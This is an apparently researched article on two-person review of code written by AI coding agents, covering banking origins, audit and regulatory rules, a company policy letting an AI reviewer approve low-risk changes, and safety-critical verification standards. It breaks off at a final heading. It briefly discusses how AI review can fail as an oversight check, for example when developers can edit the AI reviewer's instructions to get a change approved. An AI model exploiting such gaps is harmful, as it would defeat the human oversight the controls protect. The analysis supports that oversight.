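# Four-eyes review of AI-generated code before deployment

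## The four-eyes principle and how it reached software

The four-eyes principle requires two independent parties to agree to an action before it takes effect. Banks apply it to payments and also call it maker-checker. Software companies adopted it for changes to their programs, where one developer writes a change and someone else must approve it before it reaches the live system. Many companies now have AI systems write the code and have kept the rule, so the author of a change may be an AI, and sometimes the approver is too.

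### One payment, two clerks

Suppose a firm owes a supplier £4,200. A clerk enters the name, account number and amount from the supplier's invoice into the payment system, which holds the payment for review. A second clerk checks the three entries against the invoice and either releases the money or sends the payment back. The system will not accept both steps from the same login.

The second clerk's check serves two purposes. One is to stop fraud by a single person. A clerk who substitutes a cousin's account number gets nothing unless the second clerk is complicit or isn't looking. Ross Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping* (2020), a chapter of *Security Engineering*, describes how banks split their books among several clerks so that most frauds need collusion. The other purpose is to catch honest errors, such as typing £42,000 instead of £4,200. The risk of a check may deter a thief even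 if the checker is often lazy, but people who make typing slips don't know they have made them, so the second clerk has to compare the figures every time to catch them.

Errors are also more common than deliberate acts. IBM's *Data Security Controls and Procedures* (1976), a guide for managers of computer installations, attributed most data damage to accidents, which were frequent but usually limited. Deliberate acts were rarer, but each tended to do more harm.

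### Separate jobs and joint keys

The two clerks are a small case of separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that nobody can both carry it out and approve it. Bigger organisations divide the task among more people. In Anderson's example of corporate purchasing, each person does a different job and holds a different piece of evidence: a line manager decides to buy something, a purchasing clerk places the order, a store clerk records the delivery, an accounts clerk matches the invoice against the order and the delivery record and makes out a cheque, and the accounts manager signs it.

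Another arrangement requires two people to act together. In a nuclear command system, two officers may have to turn two keys at the same moment, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both. Both officers do the same thing, and neither produces work for the other to inspect. Anderson calls this dual control. Banks use it where a fraud would stay hidden for a long time, as with a letter of guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover a loan that another bank has made. The guarantor learns that something is wrong only when the borrower defaults, so it makes sense to require two managers at the start. Cashiers can easily take cash, but the bank counts the drawer every evening instead of using dual control.

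Anderson thinks separate jobs often matter more than joint approval, because they divide know-how as well as access. Code review is closer to separate jobs, because one party writes the code and the other is supposed to put effort into reading it.

### From bank ledgers to program libraries

Saltzer and Schroeder described the idea as a principle of computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), calling it separation of privilege and crediting Roger Needham with the observation in 1973. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because the keys can go to different holders, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons, so they were thinking mainly of joint keys, but elsewhere in the paper they describe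 a user who wants a file to change only if two users agree, which is close to what a code-review system does today.

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the key-holders could be programs or organisations as well as individuals, so their 1975 principle does not rule out a machine as the second party. But they were concerned with who may access information, and their principle sets no standard for how well a key-holder judges a request.

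According to IBM, programmers had traditionally started and made changes on their own, often without explicit authorisation from management, and one programmer usually wrote, tested and maintained a program. IBM considered this always suspect, though not always wrong, because application development controls every other activity on a computer and is therefore the most sensitive. Its guide already contained most parts of a modern review system. It listed fifteen functions that separate people should perform where the installation was big enough, including application programming, program testing, library management and maintenance programming. It also advised managers to treat the program library like any other file of valuable records by involving several people in changes, logging every change and comparing programs with their earlier versions.

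In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accountancy firm Ernst and Whinney, turned the accountants' practice into a formal model. Military computer security had centred on keeping secrets. *Commercial Security*, an account of their work, explains their argument that for most commercial systems the integrity of the data matters more than its confidentiality. In Anderson's restatement the model has nine rules. Important data, such as a ledger, may change only through approved procedures, and each procedure must leave the data consistent, which in a bank means that the books still balance. Each permission is a triple of person, procedure and data. For the £4,200 payment, one triple lets the first clerk enter payments in the ledger, another lets the second clerk release them, and no clerk holds both. The system must also keep a log that nobody can rewrite, with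 enough detail to reconstruct each step.

The paper quickly became influential. In October 1987, four bodies sponsored a workshop in response to it, which is covered in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The paper also drew objections. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions and found that it enforced a sensible separation of duty but still failed Clark and Wilson's rules. They also drew attention to dynamic separation of duty, in which a person's rights depend on what that person has already done. For example, two clerks may both enter and release payments, as long as neither releases their own. Code review usually works the same way, with any developer on a team allowed to write changes and to approve changes written by others.

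Anderson points out gaps in the model that are important for code. Its rules ensure that the books balance after a payment, but the payment could still have gone to the wrong account. They also require "appropriate" separation of duty without defining the term, and Anderson found little systematic discussion of what counts as appropriate, even in the accounting literature.

### The path of a code change

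A developer who wants to change a program edits a copy of the shared code and opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes for others to review before they are merged into the shared code. A reviewer, who can approve or refuse the change, sees the old and new lines together, usually with a short description of the purpose, while automatic tests run. An approval gate, a rule in the system that hosts the code, blocks the merge until the required approvals are recorded. After the merge, a build system turns the code into a working program, and deployment puts that program into use, sometimes through another gate. In some industries, formal change-control rules determine who may give which approval.

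The gate is there because organisations easily stop following a rule that exists only on paper. Anderson describes banks in California that began to ignore requests for two signatures on cheques once they had installed new processing equipment. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, the system must check every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance, and designers should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. Applied to code, this means that urgent fixes must also pass through the gate and that an approval lapses when the author adds more lines. In practice, organisations do let engineers bypass the gate in emergencies. When cash machines go down at a weekend, for example, the on-call engineer accesses the live system from home, and auditors read the logs afterwards.

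A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code in a repository (the store of a project's code and its history) with little step-by-step direction. A person, the prompter, gives it a task, and the agent edits the code, runs the tests and opens the pull request, which makes the agent the author of the change. The steps are the same as for handwritten code, but fewer people are involved. A developer who writes a change by hand has worked through the lines before anybody reviews them, whereas with an agent, the reviewer may be the first person to read the code. If the prompter approves the change, it is unclear whether the prompter counts as a full second party. If an AI reviewer (an AI system that examines changes by people or other AIs) approves it, perhaps no person has read the change.

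Software already contains a lot of code that nobody reads, such as the machine instructions a compiler produces from source code. Before engineers in safety-critical work rely on a tool's output without checking it, they ask for tool qualification, which is evidence that the tool can be trusted for that use.

### When a second approval adds protection

A second approval adds protection if the reviewer is a different party from the author, is competent, has time to review the work, tends to make mistakes on different cases than the author, is accountable for the result, and can refuse approval. The approval record may look the same even if one of these conditions is missing.

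A log can show two approvers when one party controlled both accounts. Anderson mentions the system administrator who creates two shadow users and uses them to authorise a large payment. Thieves have also taken over two clerks' computers at once, which is simpler than corrupting both clerks.

Competence means knowing enough to find the faults that matter. One measure is the miss rate, the share of real defects that a reviewer fails to report. The US Air Force's two-person rule for nuclear weapons requires each person to be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. In software, even professionals can differ widely in knowledge. Anderson considers it inevitable that a firm's top engineers know far more than its auditors, enough to do harm if they wanted to.

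Even a competent reviewer is not much use with forty changes to review in a morning. Review capacity is the amount of code that the available reviewers can examine carefully in a given time. Past that limit, changes queue up or reviewers start rubber-stamping, which means approving changes without examining them enough to find their faults. Anderson warns that staff will put only so much effort into security procedures that get in their way, and an organisation may keep performing a control as a ritual for years after everyone has forgotten its purpose. Some organisations therefore sort changes into risk tiers, based on the harm a fault could do, and give each tier its own approval rule.

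The need for different errors is less obvious, and a little arithmetic helps. The chance that a fault gets through is the chance that the author makes it, multiplied by the chance that the reviewer misses it given that the author made it:

P(fault gets through) = P(author errs) × P(reviewer misses | author errs)

Suppose an author leaves a fault in 10 changes out of 100, and the reviewer normally misses 30 per cent of faults (both figures are invented). If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any of the faults, about 3 faulty changes get through. If half of the faults come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, the reviewer misses all 5 of those and 30 per cent of the other 5, so on average 6.5 get through. Errors are correlated when two parties make them on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

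A mistake can get past several reviewers if they all share it, as happened at Citibank. For a transaction on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, the bank had to enter a transfer in its software as if it were repaying the whole loan, and direct the principal to an internal account so that the money stayed in the bank. Three employees had to review and approve the transaction. According to Cadwalader's *Second Circuit Rules in Favor of Citibank in Accidental $500m Transfer*, they all held the same wrong belief about how to enter the payment, and the bank sent out about $894 million of its own money. More approvers with the same belief would not have helped. Citibank won its appeal over roughly $500 million of the money only in September 2022, almost a year after the oral arguments, according to *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500m Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022).

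Reviewers have a reason to check the work when they are accountable for the result. IBM made accountability a test for any system subject to audit, requiring that management be able to trace responsibility for every significant event to a single person. Two signatures can weaken that accountability if each signer relies on the other to have read the document. When the reviewer is an AI, the organisation has to decide which person is accountable for its approvals.

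An approval is worth little if the reviewer cannot say no. Anderson describes helpful subordinates and authoritarian managers who bypass a control to get work done. A junior developer reviewing the team leader's change on release day is in a similar position. Safety engineering addresses this problem by formally requiring independence between the people who build a system and those who verify it.

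A merge gate can compare two account names and block a merge, but it cannot detect whether the reviewer understood the change. This matters less for fraud, where much of the protection comes from requiring a second, accountable colleague who is free to refuse. Catching honest errors depends mostly on the reviewer having competence, enough time and different blind spots from the author.

### Matching a record and judging code

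A clerk who checks a payment can compare it with the invoice, which shows what the payment should be. *Commercial Security* notes that stock lists and ledgers can be checked in a similar way, by counting the stock and the money. The records may be false. When the drug company McKesson and Robbins collapsed in 1938, a fifth of its recorded assets and inventory turned out not to exist, and the auditors had never checked the inventories, although they could have.

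Code reviewers often have no complete record to check a change against. The request may be a single sentence, such as "make the login page faster", and the reviewer has to judge whether the new lines do that for every input and do nothing else. A full specification would make the job more like the clerk's. IBM wanted specifications to cover even how a system should behave when it fails, far more than a one-line request contains. Tests record the right answers only for cases that somebody thought of. Security is even harder to check, because preventing all unauthorised use is what Saltzer and Schroeder called a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, one would have to show that one had anticipated every possible threat. The clerk is finished once all three entries match, but a code reviewer who finds nothing wrong may still have missed something.

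In accounting, balancing controls also provide a check after approval. Anderson says that if an engineer slips an extra payment into the queue, these controls reveal it after a day or two. Code has no general equivalent, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned that mistakes allowing unwanted access to a system go unnoticed in normal use because normal users do not try to gain access improperly. They therefore considered line-by-line inspection necessary for software that protects information, and wanted such software to be small and simple enough to inspect successfully.

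## What change-control rules require of the second approver

Auditors and regulators check four-eyes review against written rules, which differ a lot in how they describe the second approver. SLSA, a security framework for the software supply chain, requires a human approver at its top level. An EU regulation for financial firms refers to independent "functions". The criterion behind SOC 2, a common audit of software companies, mentions no approver. The wording mattered less when people did all the approving, but it now affects whether a company can let an AI approve changes.

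### SOC 2

SOC 2 is an audit report that software companies show their customers as evidence of good security. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria. CC8.1, the criterion on changes, is a single sentence requiring companies to authorise, test and approve their changes, among other steps. It describes a process and not an author, as the software developer James Randall observes in *Someone still has to sign it*, and it doesn't describe an approver either.

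AICPA also publishes points of focus, which suggest ways to meet each criterion. They aren't mandatory, but auditors tend to build their tests around them. According to Randall, the October 2022 revision added one on segregation of duties (also called separation of duties), so that nobody approves or tests their own work.

The company describes its own controls, and the auditor checks whether they meet the criterion and whether staff follow them. According to Randall, auditors sample change tickets, evidence of approval and testing, and the access settings that stop authors from releasing their own changes. A company that promises human approval for every pull request has to explain any merge that lacks it, even though CC8.1 doesn't require that promise. There is no fixed list of exceptions, but the company can write its own into its policy if the auditor accepts that the policy still meets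 the criterion.

### PCI DSS

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, requires companies that handle payment card data to review all custom software for vulnerabilities before release (Requirement 6.2.3). The review may be manual, automated or both.

If the code review is manual, requirement 6.2.3.1 also applies. Someone other than the author who knows code review and secure coding must review the change, and management must then review and approve it. "Management" can mean anyone formally accountable for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review takes at least three people. Assessors read the written procedure, interview staff and examine evidence from actual changes. Because reviewing is tiring, the Council also advises companies to give reviewers small amounts of code and monitor their workload,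 but companies can pass without doing this.

Because 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual reviews, a company that relies entirely on automated review avoids its rule about a second individual. The standard is therefore, oddly, stricter for manual review than for automated review. The Council's explanation of 6.2.3 recommends sign-off by management without limiting this to manual reviews, but 6.2.3 itself does not require it.

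Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles between the development and live environments, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. In small teams where one person does several jobs, extra procedures that provide accountability can achieve the same goal instead. The Council's example is a developer with an administrator account in the development environment and a separate account with ordinary user rights in the live one. This limits the damage the developer can do from either account, but it doesn't add a second person.

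### Government rules in the United States and the EU

US federal agencies use SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the national standards institute. Control AC-5 requires an agency to identify which duties need to be split between people and to set access rights to match. Under CM-3, the agency reviews each proposed change to a controlled system, approves or rejects it with security in mind, and records the decision. CM-5 restricts who can make changes. Assessors can examine the records, interview staff and test the access settings.

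None of these three controls requires two people to approve a change. NIST's optional addition to CM-5, called dual authorisation, requires two qualified people. It isn't in any of NIST's standard baselines, so it applies only if an agency adds it.

In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs IT risk at banks, insurers and other financial firms. The European Commission set out the detailed rules on software changes in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024). Article 17 requires mechanisms to ensure "the independence of the functions that approve changes" from the functions that request and implement them. The Commission requires this independence to ensure objectivity and avoid conflicts of interest.

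A function is a role or a department, so the article doesn't literally require a second person. But it may be stricter than a two-person rule in one respect. Many teams let any developer approve a colleague's code, and a firm with such teams would have to argue that a group whose members all write code can also be an independent approving function.

Article 17 covers every change to software, and the Commission notes that changes of any size carry risk. Firms must document each change's purpose, scope, timeline and expected outcome, and identify fall-back procedures. A supervisor would naturally request these documents as evidence. The main exception is for emergencies, when a firm may make the change first and assess and approve it afterwards.

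Article 16 separately requires reviews of source code, but describes them as static and dynamic testing, which means analyzing the code as written and testing the program as it runs. Software tools can do much of both, so a firm could probably satisfy this article without anyone reading the code line by line.

### SLSA

Software producers voluntarily use Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) to show customers how they made their code. The highest of the four levels in SLSA's *Source* requirements requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change on a protected branch, which is a line of development that the organisation guards with technical rules. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The two can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two reviewers.

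This rule is awkward for coding agents because identical code can need a different number of reviewers depending on which account uploads it. If an agent uploads a change under its own identity, the uploader isn't a trusted person, so the change needs two human reviewers. If the agent works through the prompter's account, the prompter may count as the uploader, and one more person is enough.

SLSA also requires reviewers to approve the final version of a change, so any lines the author adds during the review need review too. An approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, except in well-understood automatic merges. The system must also clearly show reviewers the result of the change. However, SLSA only recommends that they check the code's security, and it sets no standard for how thoroughly they read the code.

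The evidence is a set of signed-off records, called attestations, which the system that hosts the code creates when the change happens. They show who made the change and which controls were in force. If an organisation switches a control off, it can claim continuous protection only from when it switches the control back on.

SLSA allows an exception for a "trusted robot", an automated program that the organisation authorises for explicitly defined contexts. One example is Dependabot, which updates a project's external software packages. The exception applies only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or codebase. A general coding agent fits this definition badly. Even if a developer cannot alter the agent's program, they can steer what it writes through a prompt, which gives them much of the influence the rule is meant to prevent.

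### When the second approver is an AI

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a change, the agent opens a pull request, an AI reviewer approves it, and nobody else looks at it before release. This process fails SLSA's top level and would also fail NIST's dual authorisation. It is less clear whether it would fail the other rules.

CC8.1 could allow changes without a human approver, depending on how the company's policy defines approval. Practitioners have been unsure about this. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on a forum run by the compliance software company Vanta, RK asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit without human approvers for some changes, and how to stop Vanta's tests from flagging every automated merge as a failure. Even if an auditor accepts the company's policy, a tool configured to require human approval can still report failures.

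Under PCI DSS, the company could classify the AI's review as automated, which would take it outside 6.2.3.1. *AI Principles*, guidance the PCI Security Standards Council published in September 2025, makes it harder to defend relying on that classification alone. It starts from the premise that AI systems cannot accept responsibility, and advises against using them for management-level approvals. AI may create, test and deploy software, but the whole process from creation to deployment shouldn't run without a human who is involved and responsible for oversight.

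The same guidance allows an AI to provide input to an approval decision and to act once the decision is made. For software patches, the responsible human might approve each system individually or give a blanket approval, depending on the risk. So an AI could read the changes, and a person might not have to look at every one. The Council presents this as guidance, though, and companies still have to meet the standard itself.

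The PCI Security Standards Council is stricter about its own assessors. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows AI to help analyse data and review documents, but says it "cannot assume the role of an assessor". A company may therefore use AI to review code, and its assessor may use AI to go through the evidence, but a human assessor must answer for the conclusion.

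In its December 2025 guidance on DORA, *Orientierungshilfe KI*, Germany's financial supervisor BaFin says the same rules apply in principle to code written by people and by machines. BaFin is specifically concerned that generated code may call AI functions the user doesn't know about. It suggests static analysis to find them, and deeper checks of whether the code is good and understandable. The guidance is non-binding and came out of discussions with financial firms, according to PayTechLaw's *AI in the financial sector*.

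If the rules are the same for machine-written code, Article 17 requires an independent function to approve the agent's change. An AI reviewer might be part of that function, depending largely on who controls it. If the development team writes the reviewer's instructions and can edit them to get a change through, the team is in effect approving its own change. The case for independence would be stronger if a separate team controlled the reviewer. Neither Article 17 nor BaFin's passage on generated code settles the question, and a cautious bank would ask its supervisor first.

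### Mirage Security's policy

Mirage Security reports in *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* that its throughput of code changes, adjusted for headcount, rose by 146 per cent in a year. Its old policy required an engineer to sign off on every pull request, and changes were piling up in the queue. After working through the problem with its auditors at Richey May, Mirage stopped requiring human review before merging most pull requests.

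The new policy divides changes by the files they touch. A change needs approval from a person other than its author if it touches any file on a high-risk list, which includes:

- infrastructure, container and environment settings
- the workflows that test and deploy code, and the file that assigns ownership of code
- login tokens, the identity service and customer encryption
- the code that handles incoming requests and the boundaries between customers' data
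- database migrations and the interfaces between services
- the list of outside software packages

One such file makes the whole pull request high-risk. All other pull requests are low-risk and can merge with approval from either a person or the AI reviewer, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The AI reads the change, comments on problems and recommends approval or further work. A separate step then submits a formal review from a dedicated bot account, because Mirage wanted the audit trail to contain an approval, not just a comment. Unless the AI clearly recommends approval, the formal review requests changes.

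The classification rules are also on the high-risk list. Otherwise, a developer could remove a file from the list in one pull request and change that file in the next, with only the AI's approval for both.

Every week, people at Mirage review every change that merged on the AI's approval. Mirage regards this as the control that validates the others. Humans therefore still review low-risk changes, but they do so after the merge, so developers no longer wait for them. If the weekly reviewers read as carefully as before, the company mostly saves waiting time. Skimming would save more labour but lose some of the protection.

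The policy has two weak points. Files are low-risk unless someone has put them on the list, so a new and sensitive part of the program is misclassified until someone adds it. A bad change can also be live for days before a person sees it. That delay may be tolerable for a dashboard label, Mirage's own example of a small change, but it would be hard to reconcile with DORA, which provides for approval after the fact only in emergencies.

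Mirage's account is good evidence that an auditor will discuss such an arrangement under SOC 2, but weaker evidence that other auditors would accept it, since each judges a particular company's controls. Vercel, a web hosting company, has taken a similar approach. An agent reviews and merges 58 per cent of the pull requests in one large repository there without a human reviewer, according to *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026).

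### The purpose of a named signature

A signature on a change identifies someone who can explain the decision and bear the consequences if it was careless. The signer also accepts, on the organisation's behalf, the remaining risk, which is why PCI DSS reserves final approval of manually reviewed code for someone formally accountable for releases.

An AI reviewer can provide part of this. The company can log which system approved the change, and the PCI Council recommends recording the prompts and the system's reasoning where possible. Those records would make an AI's approval easier to reconstruct than a cursory approval by an engineer who remembers nothing about it. But the AI can't lose its job or answer to a regulator, and its supplier is unlikely to accept responsibility in its place. Randall finds that several big AI providers will cover customers against copyright claims over generated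 code, within limits, but none will cover the cost of code that doesn't work.

Responsibility therefore stays with the company that uses the AI. Jones Day's *BaFin's Expectations for ICT Risk Management and the Use of AI* (2026) explains that at a financial firm under DORA, the management body remains accountable for overseeing AI-related IT risk. But a board can't usefully answer for individual pull requests. The PCI Council wants one person to be responsible for an AI's actions, much as IBM did for significant events in its 1976 guide. Randall thinks auditors would object to agents that make changes through a shared account with no accountable person attached, and would object just as much if people had written the code.

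One answer is to make someone accountable for the rule instead of for each change. Randall gives the example of automatic package updates, which many companies merge as soon as the tests pass. Someone approved this class of change once, in a configuration file, and is accountable for that decision. He suspects that nobody was reading those updates anyway, so companies lost little by dropping the individual approvals.

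This works well for a narrow class of similar changes with good tests. Mirage's low-risk class is much broader, and the person who approved the policy could not have foreseen most of the changes it would allow. If one of those changes causes harm before the weekly review, that person can explain why the company trusted the AI reviewer with low-risk code, but the only explanation of why this change looked safe may be the AI's comment on the pull request.

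## Independent verification in safety-critical software standards

Software faults in aircraft, cars, trains, medical devices and industrial plant can kill people, so the standards for these products require more than a second approval before release. Developers must write down what the software has to do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and produce evidence that the two match. Someone independent of the developer must do some of the checking, and most of the standards require more independence when a fault could cause more harm. The standards assume that people write the code, so it is unclear whether a coding agent counts as a developer or as a tool.

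Written requirements give a code reviewer something to check the code against, much as an invoice does for a payment clerk, but the requirements can be wrong. Holloway and Graydon (2018) point out in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study of the aviation software standard, that the standard only ensures that software meets its requirements. If the requirements overlook a known hazard, developers can follow every rule, implement the requirements correctly, and still produce dangerous software.

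### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities normally approve airborne software under DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. A separate safety assessment first gives the software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have on the aircraft. Passenger entertainment is Level E, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, and how many of them it must meet "with independence".

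| Level | All objectives | Objectives that need independence | Worst effect of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Catastrophic |
| B | 69 | 18 | Hazardous |
| C | 62 | 5 | Major |
| D | 26 | 2 | Minor |
| E | 0 | 0 | None on safety |

*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the same totals for Levels A to D. The number of objectives that require independence is less settled. *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by the tool vendor Rapita Systems, puts each count three higher. The lower counts fit the standard better. At Level D, for example, only quality assurance objectives require independence, and Holloway and Graydon find two of them.

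DO-178C requires a second person to check the code itself only at Levels A and B, the two strictest. At Levels C and D, the only objectives that require independence concern quality assurance, in which someone with the authority to get problems corrected checks that the developers followed their own plans. A web company that requires a colleague's approval for every merge is therefore stricter on this point than DO-178C is at Level C, where a failure could significantly reduce an aircraft's safety margin.

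Level B adds thirteen independent technical checks. Holloway and Graydon's list includes checks that the requirements are accurate and consistent, the algorithms are accurate, the source code complies with its detailed requirements, and the tests have exercised enough of the code. Level A adds twelve more.

Under DO-178C, verification is independent if the person doing it did not develop the item. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from a vendor of verification tools, summarises the supporting guidance as not requiring a separate company or reporting line, because the purpose of independence is to stop one misinterpretation from affecting both the design and its verification. For the same reason, the person who writes the source code should not also write the tests based on its detailed requirements. Coding agents often write a change and its tests in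 the same session, which would break this rule at the higher software levels.

It is unclear how well these numbers are justified. Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the argument behind DO-178C and repeatedly found no stated reason why a set of objectives was sufficient. The standard's committee broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed much less about why, and less still about which levels each should apply to. The counts come from expert consensus, not measured miss rates.

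### Industrial plant, cars, trains and medical devices

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, including those in industrial plant. Its best-known independence rule applies to the functional safety assessment, an overall judgement of whether the system achieves the safety it needs. Of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs), SIL 1 requires at least an independent person to carry out the assessment, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the more independent option is appropriate when the developers have little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. A company that has just started using coding agents would probably meet at least one of these conditions.

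The car industry's version is ISO 26262, which grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the most serious. It has four degrees of independence for what it calls confirmation measures, which are reviews of key safety documents, audits of the process and the final safety assessment:

- I0: the company should carry out the measure, and if it does, it must use someone other than the author.
- I1: the company must carry out the measure, using someone other than the author.
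- I2: the reviewer must come from another team and have a different direct superior.
- I3: the reviewer must come from another department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over release.

The final assessment needs I0 at ASIL B, I2 at ASIL C and I3 at ASIL D. The review of the hazard analysis needs I3 at every grade, which makes sense because the analysis sets the grade. An ASIL D assessor looks at the evidence for the whole system and would not normally read each pull request, so ordinary code review is done in addition to these measures.

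EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, divides the work among roles including implementer, tester, verifier, validator and assessor, and restricts which roles one person may combine. The person who writes a component does not test it. At the higher integrity levels, the project manager must also not influence the validator's decisions. This protects the validator's ability to refuse approval, which a merge gate cannot do.

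Medical software is the exception because IEC 62304 doesn't require the verifier to be independent. It sorts software into classes A, B and C by the injury it could contribute to and requires more verification for the higher classes. IEC 60601-1, the general standard for medical electrical equipment such as infusion pumps, partly makes up for this by requiring the person responsible for validating a programmable system to be independent of the design team.

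IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation in any industry, has the fullest account of independence. Technical independence means that the verifiers did not develop the system and that they form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence means that they belong to a separate organisation, choose what to examine and can report findings without the developers' permission. Financial independence means that the developers don't control their budget. A National Academies report on software verification uses a looser definition, which counts anyone working on verification as independent unless they are one of the developers.

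IEEE 1012 also applies technical independence to tools. The verifiers should use their own analysis tools where they can, and should test any they share with the developers, because a fault in a shared tool could hide a fault in the product. An organisation that uses the same AI model to write and review code shares a tool in this sense.

### Developer or tool?

If a coding agent is a developer, it fills a role that the standards define for people. IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50716 all require organisations to ensure that people doing safety work are competent, usually through records of training and experience. An agent has benchmark scores, but these standards include no method for using them to judge whether it is competent for a particular safety role.

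Calling the agent a developer also creates a loophole, because the prompter did not write the code and could seemingly act as the independent verifier. But the prompter worded the task, and any misunderstanding they had of the requirement probably went into the prompt. The aviation guidance tries to prevent this kind of shared misinterpretation.

If the agent is a tool, the prompter remains the developer and somebody else has to verify the result. This reading fits the standards better. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Securing Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning Aviation* describes DO-178C in terms of human actions in design, implementation and verification, and DO-330, its companion on tool qualification, as a response to automation. A coding agent does far more than the tools DO-330 was written for, but the document at least provides a procedure for deciding how far to trust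 the agent.

### When a tool needs qualification

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output in the way the standard prescribes. The qualification must provide at least as much confidence as the process the tool replaces. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the most demanding. The required level depends on what the tool could do wrong and the level of the aircraft software.

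| Use of the tool | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks the software, and the result also justifies cutting back another process | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks the software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Requirements are stricter for tools that write code than for tools that check it, because a tool that writes code can introduce an error, while a checking tool can only miss an existing one.

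According to Holloway and Graydon, a company qualifying a tool at TQL-5 defines what it needs the tool to do, in enough detail to test it, and installs the tool correctly. It then shows that the tool's outputs meet those needs, records the exact version it used, and checks whether known problems affect this use. TQL-1 requires much more, because the tool's makers must develop it about as rigorously as Level A flight software.

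Few companies would want to qualify an AI code generator, and they can avoid it by verifying the generator's output. Aircraft developers generally don't qualify their compilers, for example, because they test the compiled program against its requirements anyway.

ISO 26262 uses similar logic in part 8. The company considers whether a tool malfunction could put an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one. If so, the company estimates its chances of preventing or catching the tool's mistakes. High confidence gives tool confidence level TCL1, which requires no qualification. Medium confidence gives TCL2 and anything lower gives TCL3, and both levels require qualification. For a TCL3 tool on an ASIL D product, the standard recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard more strongly than relying on a good record of past use.

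### Why AI models are hard to qualify

In June 2026 ELISA, a Linux Foundation project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, held a workshop in London that covered AI tools. ELISA's slides *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) list several obstacles to qualifying such tools. AI results are probabilistic, so they fit poorly into a process that depends on predictability. It may also be impossible to estimate how many false alarms and missed faults a tool will produce, or to explain how it reached a decision.

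An AI agent might produce different code for the same task each time, but the change in a pull request is fixed, so engineers can review and test it like any other. The variation matters more when a company wants to skip that work and rely on the agent's next change because the last 500 were good. Setting up the model to give the same answer to the same prompt doesn't solve this, since a slightly different prompt can lead to quite different code.

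Frequent model updates also complicate qualification, which applies to a particular version used for a particular purpose. A company would have to repeat at least part of the work for each new model. If a provider updates a hosted model without notice, even the company's record of which version it used becomes unreliable. Freezing the model helps, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, the other tools it can call and the files it reads. Car and aircraft makers also maintain their software for many years, probably longer than a provider will keep one model available.

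A language model also contains nothing suitable to inspect for TQL-1. Its behaviour comes from training, and no identifiable part of it corresponds to a requirement such as "never produce a loop without a limit". The makers of a conventional code generator can trace that requirement to the lines of code that implement it.

The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041* (2024), an unofficial clarification from the standards' user group, covers the tests that show whether an installed tool does what its users need. At TQL-1 and TQL-2, the tool's developers should not write those test cases, so an AI company's own benchmark results would not meet this objective by themselves.

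### An AI reviewer as the independent verifier

DO-178C's definition of independence requires verification by someone other than the developer, but it allows a tool to achieve equivalence to the human activity. LDRA concludes that a properly qualified tool can satisfy the independence requirement without separate personnel. LDRA benefits from this interpretation because it sells such tools, but the wording of the definition supports it. In this respect, DO-178C leaves more room for AI reviewers than SLSA, which requires human approvers at its top level.

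The formal requirements for an AI reviewer are also fairly light. Because it only checks code, it would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company used its verdict to drop another process at Level A or B. TQL-5 doesn't require anyone to examine how the tool works internally, but the company must specify what the tool will find and show that it finds it. This is manageable for a conventional analyser that looks for one kind of fault, such as division by zero. It is much harder for a reviewer that must decide whether code meets the intent of a requirement, since nobody can list in advance all the ways code can fail to do so.

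A company could try to qualify an AI reviewer for a narrower task by freezing the model and measuring its miss rate on a large set of known faults. Even then, the reviewer should probably not be the model that wrote the code. According to LDRA's summary, the aviation guidance recommends using different people or tools for verification than for development.

A company can still use an unqualified AI reviewer as an extra check, as long as engineers perform every required review themselves. The AI's comments may help them find faults sooner.

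### A change to a braking controller

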